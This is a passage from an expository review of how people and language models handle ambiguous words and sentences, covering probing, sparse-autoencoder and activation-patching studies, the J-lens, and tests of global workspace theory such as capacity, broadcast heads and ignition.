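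The classic evidence on word senses is Onifer and Swinney's *Accessing lexical ambiguities during sentence comprehension* (1981). They put 16 words, each with a common and a rare meaning, in sentences that favoured one meaning or the other. In their first experiment, 40 students listened to these sentences while deciding whether strings of letters on a screen were words. When the letters appeared right after the ambiguous word, the students were quicker to recognize words related to either meaning, even when the sentence favoured the common one. When the letters appeared 1.5 seconds later, only the meaning that fitted the sentence had this effect. Onifer and Swinney add that listeners become aware of only one meaning and can't introspect on their brief access to several.

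Using words with one meaning more common than the other answered an objection to earlier experiments. If both meanings are equally common, half the listeners might think of only one and half of only the other, and the group's average would show both even though no listener had considered both. Even so, *Processing Homophones Interactively* says there is still no definitive answer on whether context can exclude a meaning from the start.

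It is also unclear whether the two meanings compete directly. According to *The proactive brain and the fate of dead hypotheses*, the wrong meaning fades too fast for ordinary decay to explain, and mutual inhibition between the meanings doesn't seem to explain it either. People can become slower to access the wrong meaning than a neutral one that was never active, which suggests that a separate process suppresses it.

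People seem to favor one reading more strongly when the grammar is ambiguous than when a word is. *Fronto-temporal brain systems supporting spoken language comprehension* reports that the brain's response to an ambiguous word didn't depend on how dominant one meaning was, as if listeners kept both meanings until the sentence resolved the ambiguity. For ambiguous grammar, the response was stronger when the sentence ruled out a strongly preferred parse. Eye-tracking studies also found that people read sentences that stay ambiguous to the end faster than ones that eventually rule out a parse. Some researchers took this as evidence against competition, since two equally good parses should compete for longest, but *In Defense of Competition During Syntactic Ambiguity Resolution* (Vosse and Kempen, 2009) disputes that conclusion.

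### What continuations can show

Early work studied a model's readings by letting it finish the sentence. Aina and Linzen (2021), in *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous*, sampled 100 continuations for each prompt and classified the parse each one implied. After openings like "The employees understood the contract", GPT-2 usually produced some continuations in which "the contract" was an object and some in which it was the subject of a new clause. After openings like "Even though the band left the party", GPT-2 treated "the party" as a subject only 3% of the time on average. Adding a comma after "left" raised that to nearly 100%.

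The 3% could come from a weakly supported second parse, but by the formula above it could also arise without one. The jump after the comma doesn't settle which, because the comma comes before "the party" and the model can parse those words correctly the first time.

In one type of garden-path sentence, such as "The girl fed the lamb was upset", readers take over 300 milliseconds longer on the three words starting at "was" than in an unambiguous version. GPT-2's probabilities predict a delay of only about 8 milliseconds. Timkey and colleagues tested whether the predicted delay is shorter because GPT-2 keeps more parses available than people do.

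The researchers trained 20 networks that build explicit parse trees, so they could set how many parses each network kept, from 1 to 1,000. Networks that kept 2 to 10 parses predicted larger delays than those that kept 1,000, but the delays were still far smaller than the human ones. With only one parse, the parses were so poor that "was" was about equally surprising in both versions. Even when the team removed every parse with the correct reading, the predicted delay remained far too small. Timkey and colleagues conclude that people probably have a separate reanalysis process. The result also means that mild surprise at "was" is poor evidence that a model had kept the correct parse, since surprise was also mild in these networks without it.

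### Features for both parses

Better evidence requires looking inside the model. In *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) trained classifiers to read partial parses from GPT-2's internal states. They could also steer the model's predictions by using the classifiers to guide changes to those states. They described GPT-2's behaviour as "consistent with a probabilistic parallel parser".

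Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, looked for a separate representation of each parse. They worked mainly with Pythia-70m and used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's activity as a few active "features" out of many thousands. Their test sentences included 24 like "After the politician signed the bill" and 24 like "The guitarist knew the song". In both types, the last noun phrase could be the verb's object or the subject of a new clause. They estimated how much setting each feature to zero would change the balance between a continuation that fits the object reading and "was", which fits the subject reading.

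This produced 65 influential features for the "signed the bill" sentences and 155 for the "knew the song" sentences. Most were in the early layers and detected particular words, and even a feature for "the" had some influence on the preferred parse. In the later layers, the researchers found features for objects, subjects and the ends of clauses. To test these on the "signed the bill" sentences, they switched the subject features on and the object features off at the last noun, and adjusted the clause features to match. This reversed the model's preference, while changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result held on a larger set of almost 8,000 sentences of each type.

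Features for both parses were active on the ambiguous openings. Their average activations ranged from 0.27 to 0.41, and more than half of the features for each parse were active. These values are meaningful because a sparse autoencoder's features are zero on almost all text. "No decision yet" is an unlikely explanation because the active features are specific to one parse or the other. Reconstruction is also unlikely because the features are active before any later word has made the model reconsider.

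A blend of the two readings is harder to rule out. The subject and object features are separate units, which suggests separate directions, but Hanna and Mueller changed both groups at once, so it is unknown whether either reading can change alone. For the same reason, their experiment can't show whether the readings inhibit each other. To test for inhibition, researchers could strengthen one reading alone and measure the other in later layers, as with "Google" and "Apple".

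The reported activations are also averages over sentences. With more than half of the features active on each side, both kinds must occur together in at least some sentences, but possibly not in all. Hanna and Mueller also trained classifiers like those of Eisape and colleagues, which gave both parses some probability in every layer. This is weaker evidence for parallel readings than it seems, because an uncertain classifier would also give each parse some probability.

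The list of features is incomplete as well. A complete set would score 1, meaning that it reproduces the full model's preference. The two sets scored 0.20 and 3.48, and the equivalent sets for the larger Gemma-2-2b scored 0.07 and 0.23. Missing features could change the account of how the model chooses between the parses, but not the finding that features for both were active.

### One word, two senses

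The evidence for word senses is less direct. In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) compared a model's states for the same word in two sentences, such as "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". They tested GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B on roughly 160 pairs of unrelated meanings each. The two states differed most in the middle layers. In Qwen, the median cosine distance between them was 0.38 in the early layers, 0.63 in the middle and 0.42 in the late ones. Differences in word order explain only part of the distance. In Llama's middle layers, it was 0.55 for ambiguous words and 0.22 for words like "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat".

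The predictions drawn from the two states continued to diverge in the late layers, even as the states became more alike. When Scott and colleagues swapped states between sentences in a late layer, about 95% of the ten most likely next words matched those for the source sentence, compared with 23% to 34% for most early swaps. The late result shows that two states can be close together and still differ in a way that affects the output, although a high figure is unsurprising there because few layers remain that could undo the change.

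Each of these sentences supports one sense, so the experiment shows that a model builds different states for different senses, not that one state contains both. Some of the sentences also put the clue too late to affect the state at the ambiguous word. In "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", a left-to-right model computes its state for "bank" before it reaches "money" or "fishing", so the two states at that word must be identical. A test of parallel senses would stop at "She walked to the bank" and apply a separate classifier for each sense. It would then remove one sense from the state and check whether the other survived and still influenced the next words.

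### After the wrong parse fails

A transformer like GPT-2 can't revise the state it has already computed for a word, so it can correct a misreading only in the states of later words. Eisape and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 with the sentence "Even though the band left the party went on", using a probe that reads grammatical distances between words from the model's states. Before "went", the probe linked "party" to "left". After "went", the states for the earlier words hadn't changed, but the new state for "went" was closer to "party" than the state for "left" was, so the probe linked "party" to "went" instead.

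Hanna and Mueller distinguish two ways a model might recover. In repair, it goes back to the features for the earlier parses and selects among them. In reanalysis, it ignores those features and works out the structure again from the words. They gave Gemma-2-2b complete sentences such as "The boy fed the chicken smiled" (in which someone fed the chicken to the boy) and asked questions such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" Gemma answered 83% of the questions correctly for sentences of the "knew the song" type and 71% for the "signed the bill" type, where guessing would give 50%.

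The features behind these answers barely overlapped with those that had determined the next word (0% for one type and 0.2% for the other), and changing the subject and object features barely affected the answers. Both results count against repair. But the most influential features for the questions mostly promoted "Yes" or "No", and some were typically active on phrases like "Of course". These features weren't grammatical, so Hanna and Mueller found no sign of human-like reanalysis either.

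### How an abandoned parse affects the next sentence

Gemma may not use the old parse to answer questions, but models do use it when they continue a text. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, gave models a garden-path sentence, "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", followed by the start of another, "While the nurse washed". The measure $L$ is the log-odds of continuing with "the baby," (an object) over ", the baby" (the start of a new clause). Two things other than the abandoned parse could affect $L$, namely the missing comma and the particular verb, so Ding also used versions with a comma and versions with "slept", which can't take an object:

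$$A = (L_{\text{hunted, no comma}} - L_{\text{slept, no comma}}) - (L_{\text{hunted, comma}} - L_{\text{slept, comma}})$$

The remaining effect appears only when the comma is absent and the verb allows an object, which are the conditions for the wrong parse. On the main set of sentences, $A$ was positive in all 22 models and averaged 0.72, which roughly doubles the odds of an object. That is 76% of the effect of a sentence in which the deer really is the object. When Ding replaced "the deer" with "they", which can't be the object of "hunted", about two-thirds of the effect disappeared, so the effect doesn't come mainly from a habit of leaving out commas.

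Ding then used activation patching to locate the effect in nine models. Replacing the states for "the deer" with those from the version with a comma reduced the effect to an average of 37% of its original size, and to almost nothing in Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Replacing the states for "ran into the woods" left nearly all of it. The words "the deer" were the same before and after the replacement, so the models must have been using the parse in the old states, not reconstructing the object reading from the stored words alone. In two models, replacing the states only in the upper half of the network left the effect unchanged, so the relevant information is in the lower and middle layers.

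The correct parse has its own effect. The more surprising "ran" was, the less surprising a later garden-path sentence was, and this effect came from the states after the correction. Both parses therefore remain available, but largely at different positions in the text. Hanna and Mueller, by contrast, found features for both parses at the same word, before the correction.

The two effects can mask each other. After a garden-path sentence, up to 29% of some models' continuations were themselves garden-path sentences without commas. These continuations follow the correct parse of the first sentence, so simply counting objects made the abandoned parse appear to have the opposite effect.

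### Can models state both readings?

Putting two readings of a sentence into words takes more than detecting that it is ambiguous. *Trick or Neat (2025)* found that linear classifiers can reliably tell ambiguous sentences from unambiguous ones using a model's internal states, and *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs (2025)* found that a small number of neurons is enough to do this for questions. These signals could mark a sentence as ambiguous without containing either of its readings.

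Models' answers often don't reflect a sentence's ambiguity. *Correct-Detect (2025)* asked people and models which noun an ambiguous "he" or "she" refers to, and let them say it was unclear. Llama 3.1's answers were 25.7% consistent for unambiguous sentences and 23.6% for ambiguous ones, and GPT-4o's were 43.5% and 40.4%. People's consistency changed about four times as much between the two kinds of sentence. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

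Other tests ask models for the readings themselves. *It Depends (2025)* mentions things such as a helicopter, an owl and a drum, then asks "Why can it fly?", where "it" could be the helicopter or the owl. *Uncovering the Fragility of Trustworthy LLMs through Chinese Textual Ambiguity (2025)* distinguishes noticing an ambiguity from producing every plausible interpretation. *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference? (2025)* asks models to list all possible referents of a pronoun and, in a separate task, to choose from a list. It also cites earlier findings that models can register an ambiguity but not explain it.

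These tests are useful for judging a model's answers, but they provide little evidence about whether the model holds both readings in parallel. A model that lists both the helicopter and the owl might have represented both when it read "it", or might have found the second only when asked for a list. A model that names only the owl might also have represented both and failed to report one.

### Rival readings and the workspace

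If an abandoned parse still affects the next sentence, the correct parse has not completely displaced it. That is weak evidence against a workspace, because people show the same effect. In the human experiment that Ding adapted, participants completed fragments with an object 33.6% of the time after a garden-path sentence and 29.1% after a version with a comma. *Good enough processing*, a review of human studies, also reports that remnants of an earlier parse can affect people's later answers. Global workspace theory is compatible with this because it allows contents outside the workspace to have unconscious effects.

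The fact that both parses are active before the correction has little bearing on workspace theory. Onifer and Swinney's listeners briefly had both meanings of an ambiguous word available but became aware of only one. A workspace theorist could say that specialized language processes keep both readings until one wins access to the workspace. The relevant test is whether many different processes can use both readings at the same depth, or only the stronger one.

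No experiment has fully tested this, but Hanna and Mueller's questions provide partial evidence. The subject and object features strongly affected the next word but had almost no effect on answers about who did what. This was true of features for both parses, so neither parse affected as wide a range of tasks as workspace content would be expected to. Ding also found that effects differed between tasks. Models often answered "yes" when asked whether the man hunted the deer, but the sentences that produced this answer more often were not the ones whose abandoned parse affected the next sentence more.

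Models also seem to retain information that a text explicitly corrects. Ding gave nine models texts such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." In eight of them, the first statement still made "Thursday" a more likely answer to a later prompt for the day than it was in a control text where Thursday was the day of a dinner. In six models, blocking the answer's attention to the first statement made no difference, but blocking every later position's attention to it removed the effect. In those models, the old day must have reached the answer through states computed after the first statement, possibly including those for the correction. In the two largest models, the old day reached the answer at least partly through direct attention to the first statement.

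## How many contents the middle layers hold, and how they displace one another

A model can still use an old meeting day or an abandoned parse after the text has moved on, partly because attention can retrieve it from an earlier position. How much the model can hold ready at a single position is a separate question, and the most detailed attempt to answer it is in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Most of the paper's experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and nearly all relied on the J-lens, so what they can count depends on how that lens works.

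### How the J-lens turns a middle layer into words

The logit lens reads a middle layer as if the later layers would add nothing, while the J-lens uses an estimate of what those layers usually do. Adding a tiny vector to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ changes the last layer's vector at that position and, through attention, at later positions $t'$. If the added vector is small enough, the resulting change is proportional to it, so a matrix can describe the relationship. This matrix is the Jacobian, and each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final vector changes with one number in the middle vector.

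A Jacobian from a single text mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular use that this text makes of it. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the Jacobian over positions and over 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{text},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

For example, a push along some direction might raise the logit of "spider" by 0.3 in every text, and raise the logit of "eight" by 0.9 in the one text in a hundred that is about counting legs. Averaged over all texts, the push adds 0.3 to "spider" and only 0.009 to "eight", so the lens links this direction to "spider".

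The last step is the same as in the logit lens:

$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(J_\ell\, h_\ell)$$

The result is a score for every token in the vocabulary. Combining $J_\ell$ with the unembedding matrix also gives each token its own direction at layer $\ell$, called its J-lens vector.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the AI platform Hugging Face, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 and led from layer 22 to 24, before "legs" and "claws" replaced it. The J-lens can therefore show an intermediate step that the model never outputs. The tuned lens often misses such steps because it is trained to predict the final output.

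The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of J-lens vectors can reproduce any state at all, and in many different ways. To get a meaningful set, Gurnee and colleagues allowed only a few vectors at a time and only positive amounts of each. With $v_w$ as the J-lens vector of token $w$, the J-space at a layer is

$$\left\{\sum_{w \in S} c_w v_w \;:\; c_w \ge 0,\ |S| \le k\right\}$$

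where $k$ is usually no more than 25. The J-space component of a state is the closest point in this set, and the rest of the state lies outside the J-space. Both parts use the same neurons and the same dimensions, so the J-space isn't a separate compartment.

In Sonnet 4.5, the readouts make sense only in layers from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. In earlier layers they are mostly noise, and in later ones they show the next word. The paper treats this middle band as the possible workspace.

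### Report, reasoning and selective damage

The J-lens picks out directions that make the model likely to say a word, so changing them should change what the model says. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then swapped "Soccer" for "Rugby" in the J-space, the model named rugby. A more informative experiment used concept vectors that the team had made without the lens, by averaging the model's states. Only 6% to 7% of a typical vector's variance lay in the J-space. The team rescaled the J-space part and the remainder to the same size and swapped each in turn. Swapping the J-space part brought the new answer into the model's top five in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%. That 5% disappeared when the team held the concept's J-lens coordinates at their original values, so the remainder had been acting through the J-space.

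The pattern was similar for unstated steps in reasoning, such as "spider" in a question about the legs of the animal that spins webs. Across 90 such questions, swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of cases. Swapping the rest did so in 28% of cases, or 6% when the J-lens coordinates were held fixed. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout in that order with increasing depth.

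The same vector can serve several purposes, but not reliably. Across swaps of countries, numbers, months and animals, the answer changed as expected in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when Gurnee and colleagues doubled the strength of the swap. Failures were most common when the original concept was weak in the J-space before the swap.

To see what the model could do without these contents, the team removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position, except those for words the model was about to say. When they did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to almost zero. The model remained almost as good at judging sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding an answer in a passage. The quality of its translations, summaries and sonnets dropped well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Performance on maths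 problems fell much less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

This division between flexible and routine processing is close to what global workspace theory predicts, but it doesn't show that the contents compete, because a store with unlimited capacity could matter just as much for two-step questions.

### Twenty-five directions, six words

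To estimate how much the J-space holds, Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed each state from J-lens vectors, adding one at a time. They stopped when the next vector improved the reconstruction less than a control based on random directions did. The count was near zero in the first third of the model and levelled off at a median of about 25 in the middle band. Those 25 vectors explained at most 10% more of the variance than the same number of random directions.

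The count describes only a typical load, and neither it nor the 10% is a capacity limit. *J-Space* points out that the 10% also doesn't mean the J-space uses a tenth of the model's dimensions or contains a tenth of the information. Most of a state describes other things, such as syntax, but that doesn't show whether the remaining part is full.

The 25 directions also overlap in meaning, so they represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After the model had read the single word "shark", the readout included "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". Dehaene and Naccache suspected that this redundancy explained why 25 is so much higher than the usual estimate of three or four items for human working memory. They suggested that the J-space might hold something closer to one overall "state of mind".

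The list experiments came closer to counting separate contents. The model read lists of 80 words separated by commas, and at each comma the team checked which list words were among the top 25 in the J-lens readout. In lists of unrelated words, about six of the words read so far were in the top 25 at any comma. This number stayed flat as the model read further, because older words dropped out as new ones entered.

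The figure of six counts a word as present if it reaches the top 25 at any layer in the middle band. At a single layer, only one or two list words were present. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that a model can increase its capacity by keeping different contents in different layers. But the single-layer figure is more relevant for an MLP that has to combine several contents, because it reads the stream at only one depth. That figure may be low partly because the readout has only 25 places. If "shark" brings eleven related words with it, two such words and their related words fill 24 of those places.

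Lists from one category gave a very different result. After the model had read only the first few names on a list of 80 animals, nearly all 80 were in the readout. The model can't have been remembering words it hadn't read, so it must have been representing the category, which the J-lens shows as many animal names. The capacity for related words therefore isn't really 80.

After a list of eight animals, a single colour word was enough to make colours dominate the readout and most of the animals disappear. The team also built lists from four blocks of 20 words, each block from its own category. A category appeared at the start of its block, remained until the end, and was gone within a few words of the next block's start. Individual words could stay in the readout long after the model had read them, as long as the category continued. When they disappear therefore depends on what comes next,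 not just on how many words have passed.

The word "displacement" can mislead here, because the stream at each new position in a transformer starts from the embedding of the current token. When the model reads "red", the animals are represented at that position only if attention brings information about them forward or later layers work them out again. When they vanish, the model has stopped bringing them forward or recomputing them, and nothing has removed them from their own positions. In the brain, by contrast, the same workspace neurons have to stop representing one content before they can represent another.

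A preliminary experiment suggests that contents from earlier positions remain useful. Dehaene and Naccache proposed testing whether the model could link two items across a gap, which people seem to need conscious access to do. Jack Lindsey, one of the Anthropic researchers, adapted this into sequences in which the first word determines the last. For instance, whenever "violin" comes first, "river" comes last, with a varying number of distracting words between them. Ablating the J-space made the model worse at predicting "river" across long gaps but not when the two words were adjacent. It is unclear whether "violin" stayed in the readout throughout the gap or came back when it was needed to predict "river".

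### Two things in mind at once

When the model copied the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on two other things, whether both appeared at the same point in the sentence depended on what they were. When they were citrus fruits and farm animals, words for both appeared at "ook", a fragment of "crookedly", and neither appeared at "on". When they were citrus fruits and the value of 3² − 2, the fruits appeared at "ook" and the answer, seven, appeared at "on".

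At tokens where one content was in the top ten, Gurnee and colleagues found the other there too at these rates, compared with the control that used separate prompts:

| Held at the same time | Other content also present | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a mental calculation | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The two concepts overlapped about as often as they would if they had no effect on each other. The concept and the calculation overlapped less than a third as often as in the control. To measure the overall effect, the team checked whether each content reached the top five anywhere in the sentence. The answer to the calculation reached the top five in 95% of trials when the calculation was the only extra task, and in 72% when the model also had to think about a concept. The rates for the other contents fell less.

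The fall from 95% to 72% in how often the answer appeared is the best evidence in the paper that one content can hinder another. If the model had handled the two tasks at different words without interference, the answer should have appeared somewhere in the sentence just as often. But the instructions could also explain the fall, since a prompt with two requests may lead the model to give each less weight, or to skip the calculation on some trials, even if there is room for both. The measure also records only whether "seven" appeared in the readout, not whether the model could have given the right answer if asked.

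The result for two concepts may still fit a capacity limit. The lists suggested that a layer can hold one or two unrelated words, so two topics may be just within the limit. Adding a third and a fourth topic would show whether the overlap falls. The calculation may interfere sooner because it needs several contents in turn, including the sum itself, nine and seven. If so, the limit applies to how much the model can work on as well as how many topics it can keep available.

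Dehaene and Naccache asked for this kind of test before the results existed, because interference between two tasks is a standard sign of the human bottleneck. They think the results point to a system with limited capacity, though its limits may differ from ours.

### How contents reach other components

A content in the J-space can spread in two directions, to later layers at the same position and to later positions in the text. For the first, the paper compares how strongly the next MLP responds to different directions $v$ of equal length:

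$$\text{gain}(v) = \frac{\lVert \text{MLP}(v) \rVert}{\text{median over random } r \text{ of } \lVert \text{MLP}(r) \rVert}$$

J-lens vectors reach their tenfold gain only in the middle band, and their gain in the early layers is about 1. The gain for the output directions of individual neurons in the previous MLP stays near 1 throughout, so the next MLP doesn't respond this strongly to everything the model writes. Gurnee and colleagues also compared each neuron's weights with equal numbers of J-lens vectors and neuron directions, so an even split would be 50%. The closest match was a J-lens vector for about 15% of neurons before the middle band and 60% to 65% within it. Many neurons are therefore positioned to read J-lens vectors.

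For the second direction, the team looked for attention heads that copy J-space contents. They passed J-lens vectors through each head's value and output matrices and checked whether the result was large and still closer to the original vector than to the other J-lens vectors. The top 1% of heads in the middle band, which they call broadcast heads, did much better on both measures than the best heads for any comparison set. One comparison set was the J-lens vectors after a random rotation, which preserves the angles between them but changes their directions.

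Ablating the broadcast heads had these effects, compared with ablating equally many random heads in the same layers:

- At the most affected layers, 67% of the original top 25 J-lens words remained in the top 25, against 86% in the control.
- The model's most likely next word changed at 5% of positions, against 2%.
- The rate at which the model could report an injected concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09, with no loss in the control.

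In the last of these tests, the researchers add a J-lens vector, such as the one for "lightning", to the model's states while it reads the user's message, then ask it which thought they injected. The concept isn't in the text, so the information has to be carried from the message to the answer, and this mostly fails without the broadcast heads. Any backup heads evidently can't take over, whereas in GPT-2 Small, backup heads copy "Mary" when the name movers are removed.

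These heads could form part of a shared mechanism for access, but any competition they create is between positions, not between contents at the same position. A head's value and output matrices are linear, so if one position holds both citrus fruits and farm animals, the head copies the sum of what it would copy for each. But the head has a fixed total of attention to divide among positions, so an animal word eight places back could lose attention to a recent colour. Nobody has yet checked whether the broadcast heads' attention shifts when the colours begin.

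### Does the lens create its own workspace?

Butlin and his co-authors worry that the J-lens finds influential directions by construction, and this worry applies to the evidence for broadcast as well. But a direction could affect many later words without having the specific pattern of effects that the paper reports. In one experiment, the model read a passage with lines of a fixed width. When it continued the passage, it broke the lines at roughly the right place, and changing every number in the forties to one in the sixties in the J-space made no difference. When asked how long a line was, it answered 46, and the same change made it answer 65. Merely selecting powerful directions wouldn't explain why the change affected the model's answer about line length but not where it broke the lines.

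Some of the evidence also doesn't depend on the lens. Nanda cites a follow-up on the arithmetic problem that used average differences between the model's states instead of J-lens vectors. The intermediate results mattered at the same depths as in the J-lens experiment. These replies support the claim that the J-space corresponds to something real in the model, but they don't show that the capacity counts are right.

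The counts are also less accurate because ideas without a token of their own have no J-lens vector. For a question whose unstated step is photosynthesis, the closest the J-lens came was the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 words, it averages the model's states just before that word would naturally appear and finds the direction that best separates those states from the others. The template lens ranked "photosynthesis" first. Swapping its vector for "Tchaikovsky" with the one for "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, which the J-lens couldn't do with the fragments "tch" and "beeth".

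The template lens worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, while the J-lens did much worse on longer ones. But the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does. It would still be worth repeating the list experiments with the template lens, because if it also found about six unrelated words using a vocabulary of whole words, that number would be less likely to reflect how the tokenizer splits them.

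### Lack of room or lack of relevance

Even with a perfect lens, the animals might vanish because they are no longer useful for predicting the text. Once a list has moved on to colours, another animal is an unlikely next word, so it would make sense for the model to stop representing the animals prominently even if it had room for thousands of contents. The J-lens would exaggerate the change, because it ranks words by how strongly the model is disposed to output them now or later. This explanation is supported by the appearance of animals that had not yet appeared in the text, since they were relevant to what came next but did not need to be stored.

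Lists of unrelated words are harder to explain in this way, because only about six words remain even though none is obviously more relevant than the others. But recent words are generally a better guide to what follows than older ones, so a model might retain them by default. The experiment with two tasks is less open to this objection because the instructions make both contents relevant throughout the sentence. However, it also provides the weakest evidence for a limit, since two concepts coexisted freely and only the calculation got noticeably worse.

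A test could separate the two explanations by keeping the older contents relevant after new ones arrive. The model could read a list of animals and then a list of colours, with an instruction to notice whenever a colour matches one of the animals. It would then need the animals at every colour word. If they still disappeared as the list of animals grew longer, and the model began to miss matches, a lack of room would be the more likely cause. However, attention can retrieve one animal at a time from its original position, so the task would have to require several animals at once, for example by asking how many animals match each colour.

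### A replication on an open model

In the responses to the paper by Dehaene and colleagues, Nanda reports trying, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, to reproduce its results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model with 64 layers. They computed the lens from only 25 texts, which was reasonable because the original paper had found that ten texts were almost as good as a thousand.

The results were mixed. Swapping J-lens vectors only weakly changed what the model reported. Instructing the model to think about something affected the readout with moderate success. Tests on translation and misspelled words worked, but those on rhyme and arithmetic failed. Nanda thinks the failures could be due to experimental error or a less capable model. The middle band was also less distinct than in Claude and seemed to consist of two or three overlapping bands.

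The most awkward result came from two-step questions, such as those where the model should first work out "France" and then "Paris". If it does, swapping the country should be more effective than swapping the city in the layers between those steps. Sonnet 4.5 showed this pattern, and swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer by about 17% of the model's depth. In Qwen, however, swapping the answer always worked better. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and that the vectors for "France" and "Paris" overlap, so swapping one partly swaps the other.

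He is nevertheless convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives useful access to it. He is less sure of the detailed claims about its structure, including the capacity and broadcast results, and thinks some may not carry over to other models. His reported experiments on Qwen don't cover the lists, the two simultaneous tasks or the broadcast heads.

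Qwen also illustrates how much the J-lens depends on a model's vocabulary. Its tokenizer has single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". The team found that this phrase and three similar ones appeared in the readout when the model read an ambiguous sentence, such as "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat." Steering the model away from them made it less likely to recognize the pun. The J-lens would miss the same content in a model with an English vocabulary, which has no single token for such a phrase, and any count of active contents would leave it out.

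### What lets a content in

Gurnee and colleagues say they haven't identified how a content enters the J-space, but they show that the model's task makes a large difference. In one experiment, the model read the same passage after one of two questions. When the model was asked for the next word, it chose one in the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the readout. When it was asked about the time of the events, "past" appeared as it read the passage. With line widths, too, numbers were absent from the readout while the model was only continuing the text, but appeared at 20 positions when it had to report the width.

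How strongly the model represents a content outside the J-space doesn't seem to determine whether that content enters it. The researchers trained probes for properties such as past tense or the Python programming language and removed the J-space part from each probe. A past-tense sentence raised the tense probe's reading by six standard deviations, but "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking. Telling the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was in Python moved "python" sharply up the ranking but left the Python probe's reading almost unchanged.

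That rules out a simple contest in which the strongest representation always enters, but global workspace theory doesn't require one. People can miss a gorilla in plain sight when attending to something else. The results are also compatible with no contest at all. The question about tense might activate components that write "past" into the stream, regardless of what else is there. Each content would then have its own gate, which opens when the task requires that content, and the J-space would usually contain few things because most tasks require few.

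The weights give a small clue to where the components that admit contents to the J-space might be. Neurons that read J-space directions are most common early in the middle band, and neurons that write to them are most common late in it, where the model is preparing its output. The contents that matter for reasoning have to enter earlier, so the components that admit them may be a minority of those that write to the J-space, and attention heads may admit much of this content.

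A task that calls for more than one property could distinguish separate gates from a shared contest. The model could read the same passage after being asked for its tense, its dialect and its tone, first one at a time and then all together. If the gates are separate, "past" should appear as readily when the model is asked for all three properties as when it is asked only for tense. If the properties compete, each added property should make the others less likely to appear, and strengthening "British" directly in an early layer should make "past" even less likely to appear.

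## Whether models settle on one reading all at once

Competition between representations for a place in the J-space could end gradually, with one strengthening as the other fades, or abruptly. Dehaene's version of global workspace theory predicts an abrupt end, called ignition. The most direct test of this prediction in a language model uses a word that is partly one country and partly another.

### Two countries in one word

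The mixed-embedding experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. As the researchers raised country A's proportion $\alpha$ in the mixture, they measured how far the state $h(\alpha)$ at the mixed word had moved, at each layer, from the pure-B state towards the pure-A state:

$$\text{share}(\alpha) = \frac{\big(h(\alpha)-h(0)\big)\cdot\big(h(1)-h(0)\big)}{\lVert h(1)-h(0)\rVert^2}$$

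The share is always 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A, so only the shares for mixtures are informative. If the mixture is 30% A, the share is about 0.3 at a layer that passes the mixture on and near 0 at a layer that has settled on B.

In the early layers, the share rose roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about layer 38, where the J-space's middle band begins, it was close to either 0 or 1 and switched at a threshold value of $\alpha$. This measure doesn't use the J-lens, so it is independent evidence that something changes at that depth.

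The switch sharpens over many layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured its width, which is how much $\alpha$ must change to move the share from 10% to 90%. A perfectly proportional response has a width of 0.8. The width fell steeply between about layers 21 and 42, so much of the sharpening happens before the middle band starts.

They then measured the J-space separately, using only the part of the state that lies along the two countries' J-lens directions. They compared this with what was left of the state after removing its 16 strongest J-lens vectors. Both parts developed a sharp switch, but the switch in the J-space part was somewhat narrower throughout and reached its minimum width earlier. In the J-lens rankings, when the word was clearly one country, that country ranked highly after only a few layers, but when the mixture was balanced, neither country did until about layer 38.

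Individual trials could still fall in the middle even when the average was sharp, so the researchers took the mixture that was most ambiguous on average for each pair and examined its sentences individually. In early layers, nearly all the shares were close to 0.5. About halfway through the model, the J-space shares had split into one cluster near 0 and another near 1, while many shares for the rest of the state were still near 0.5. By the middle of the band, both sets of shares had split.

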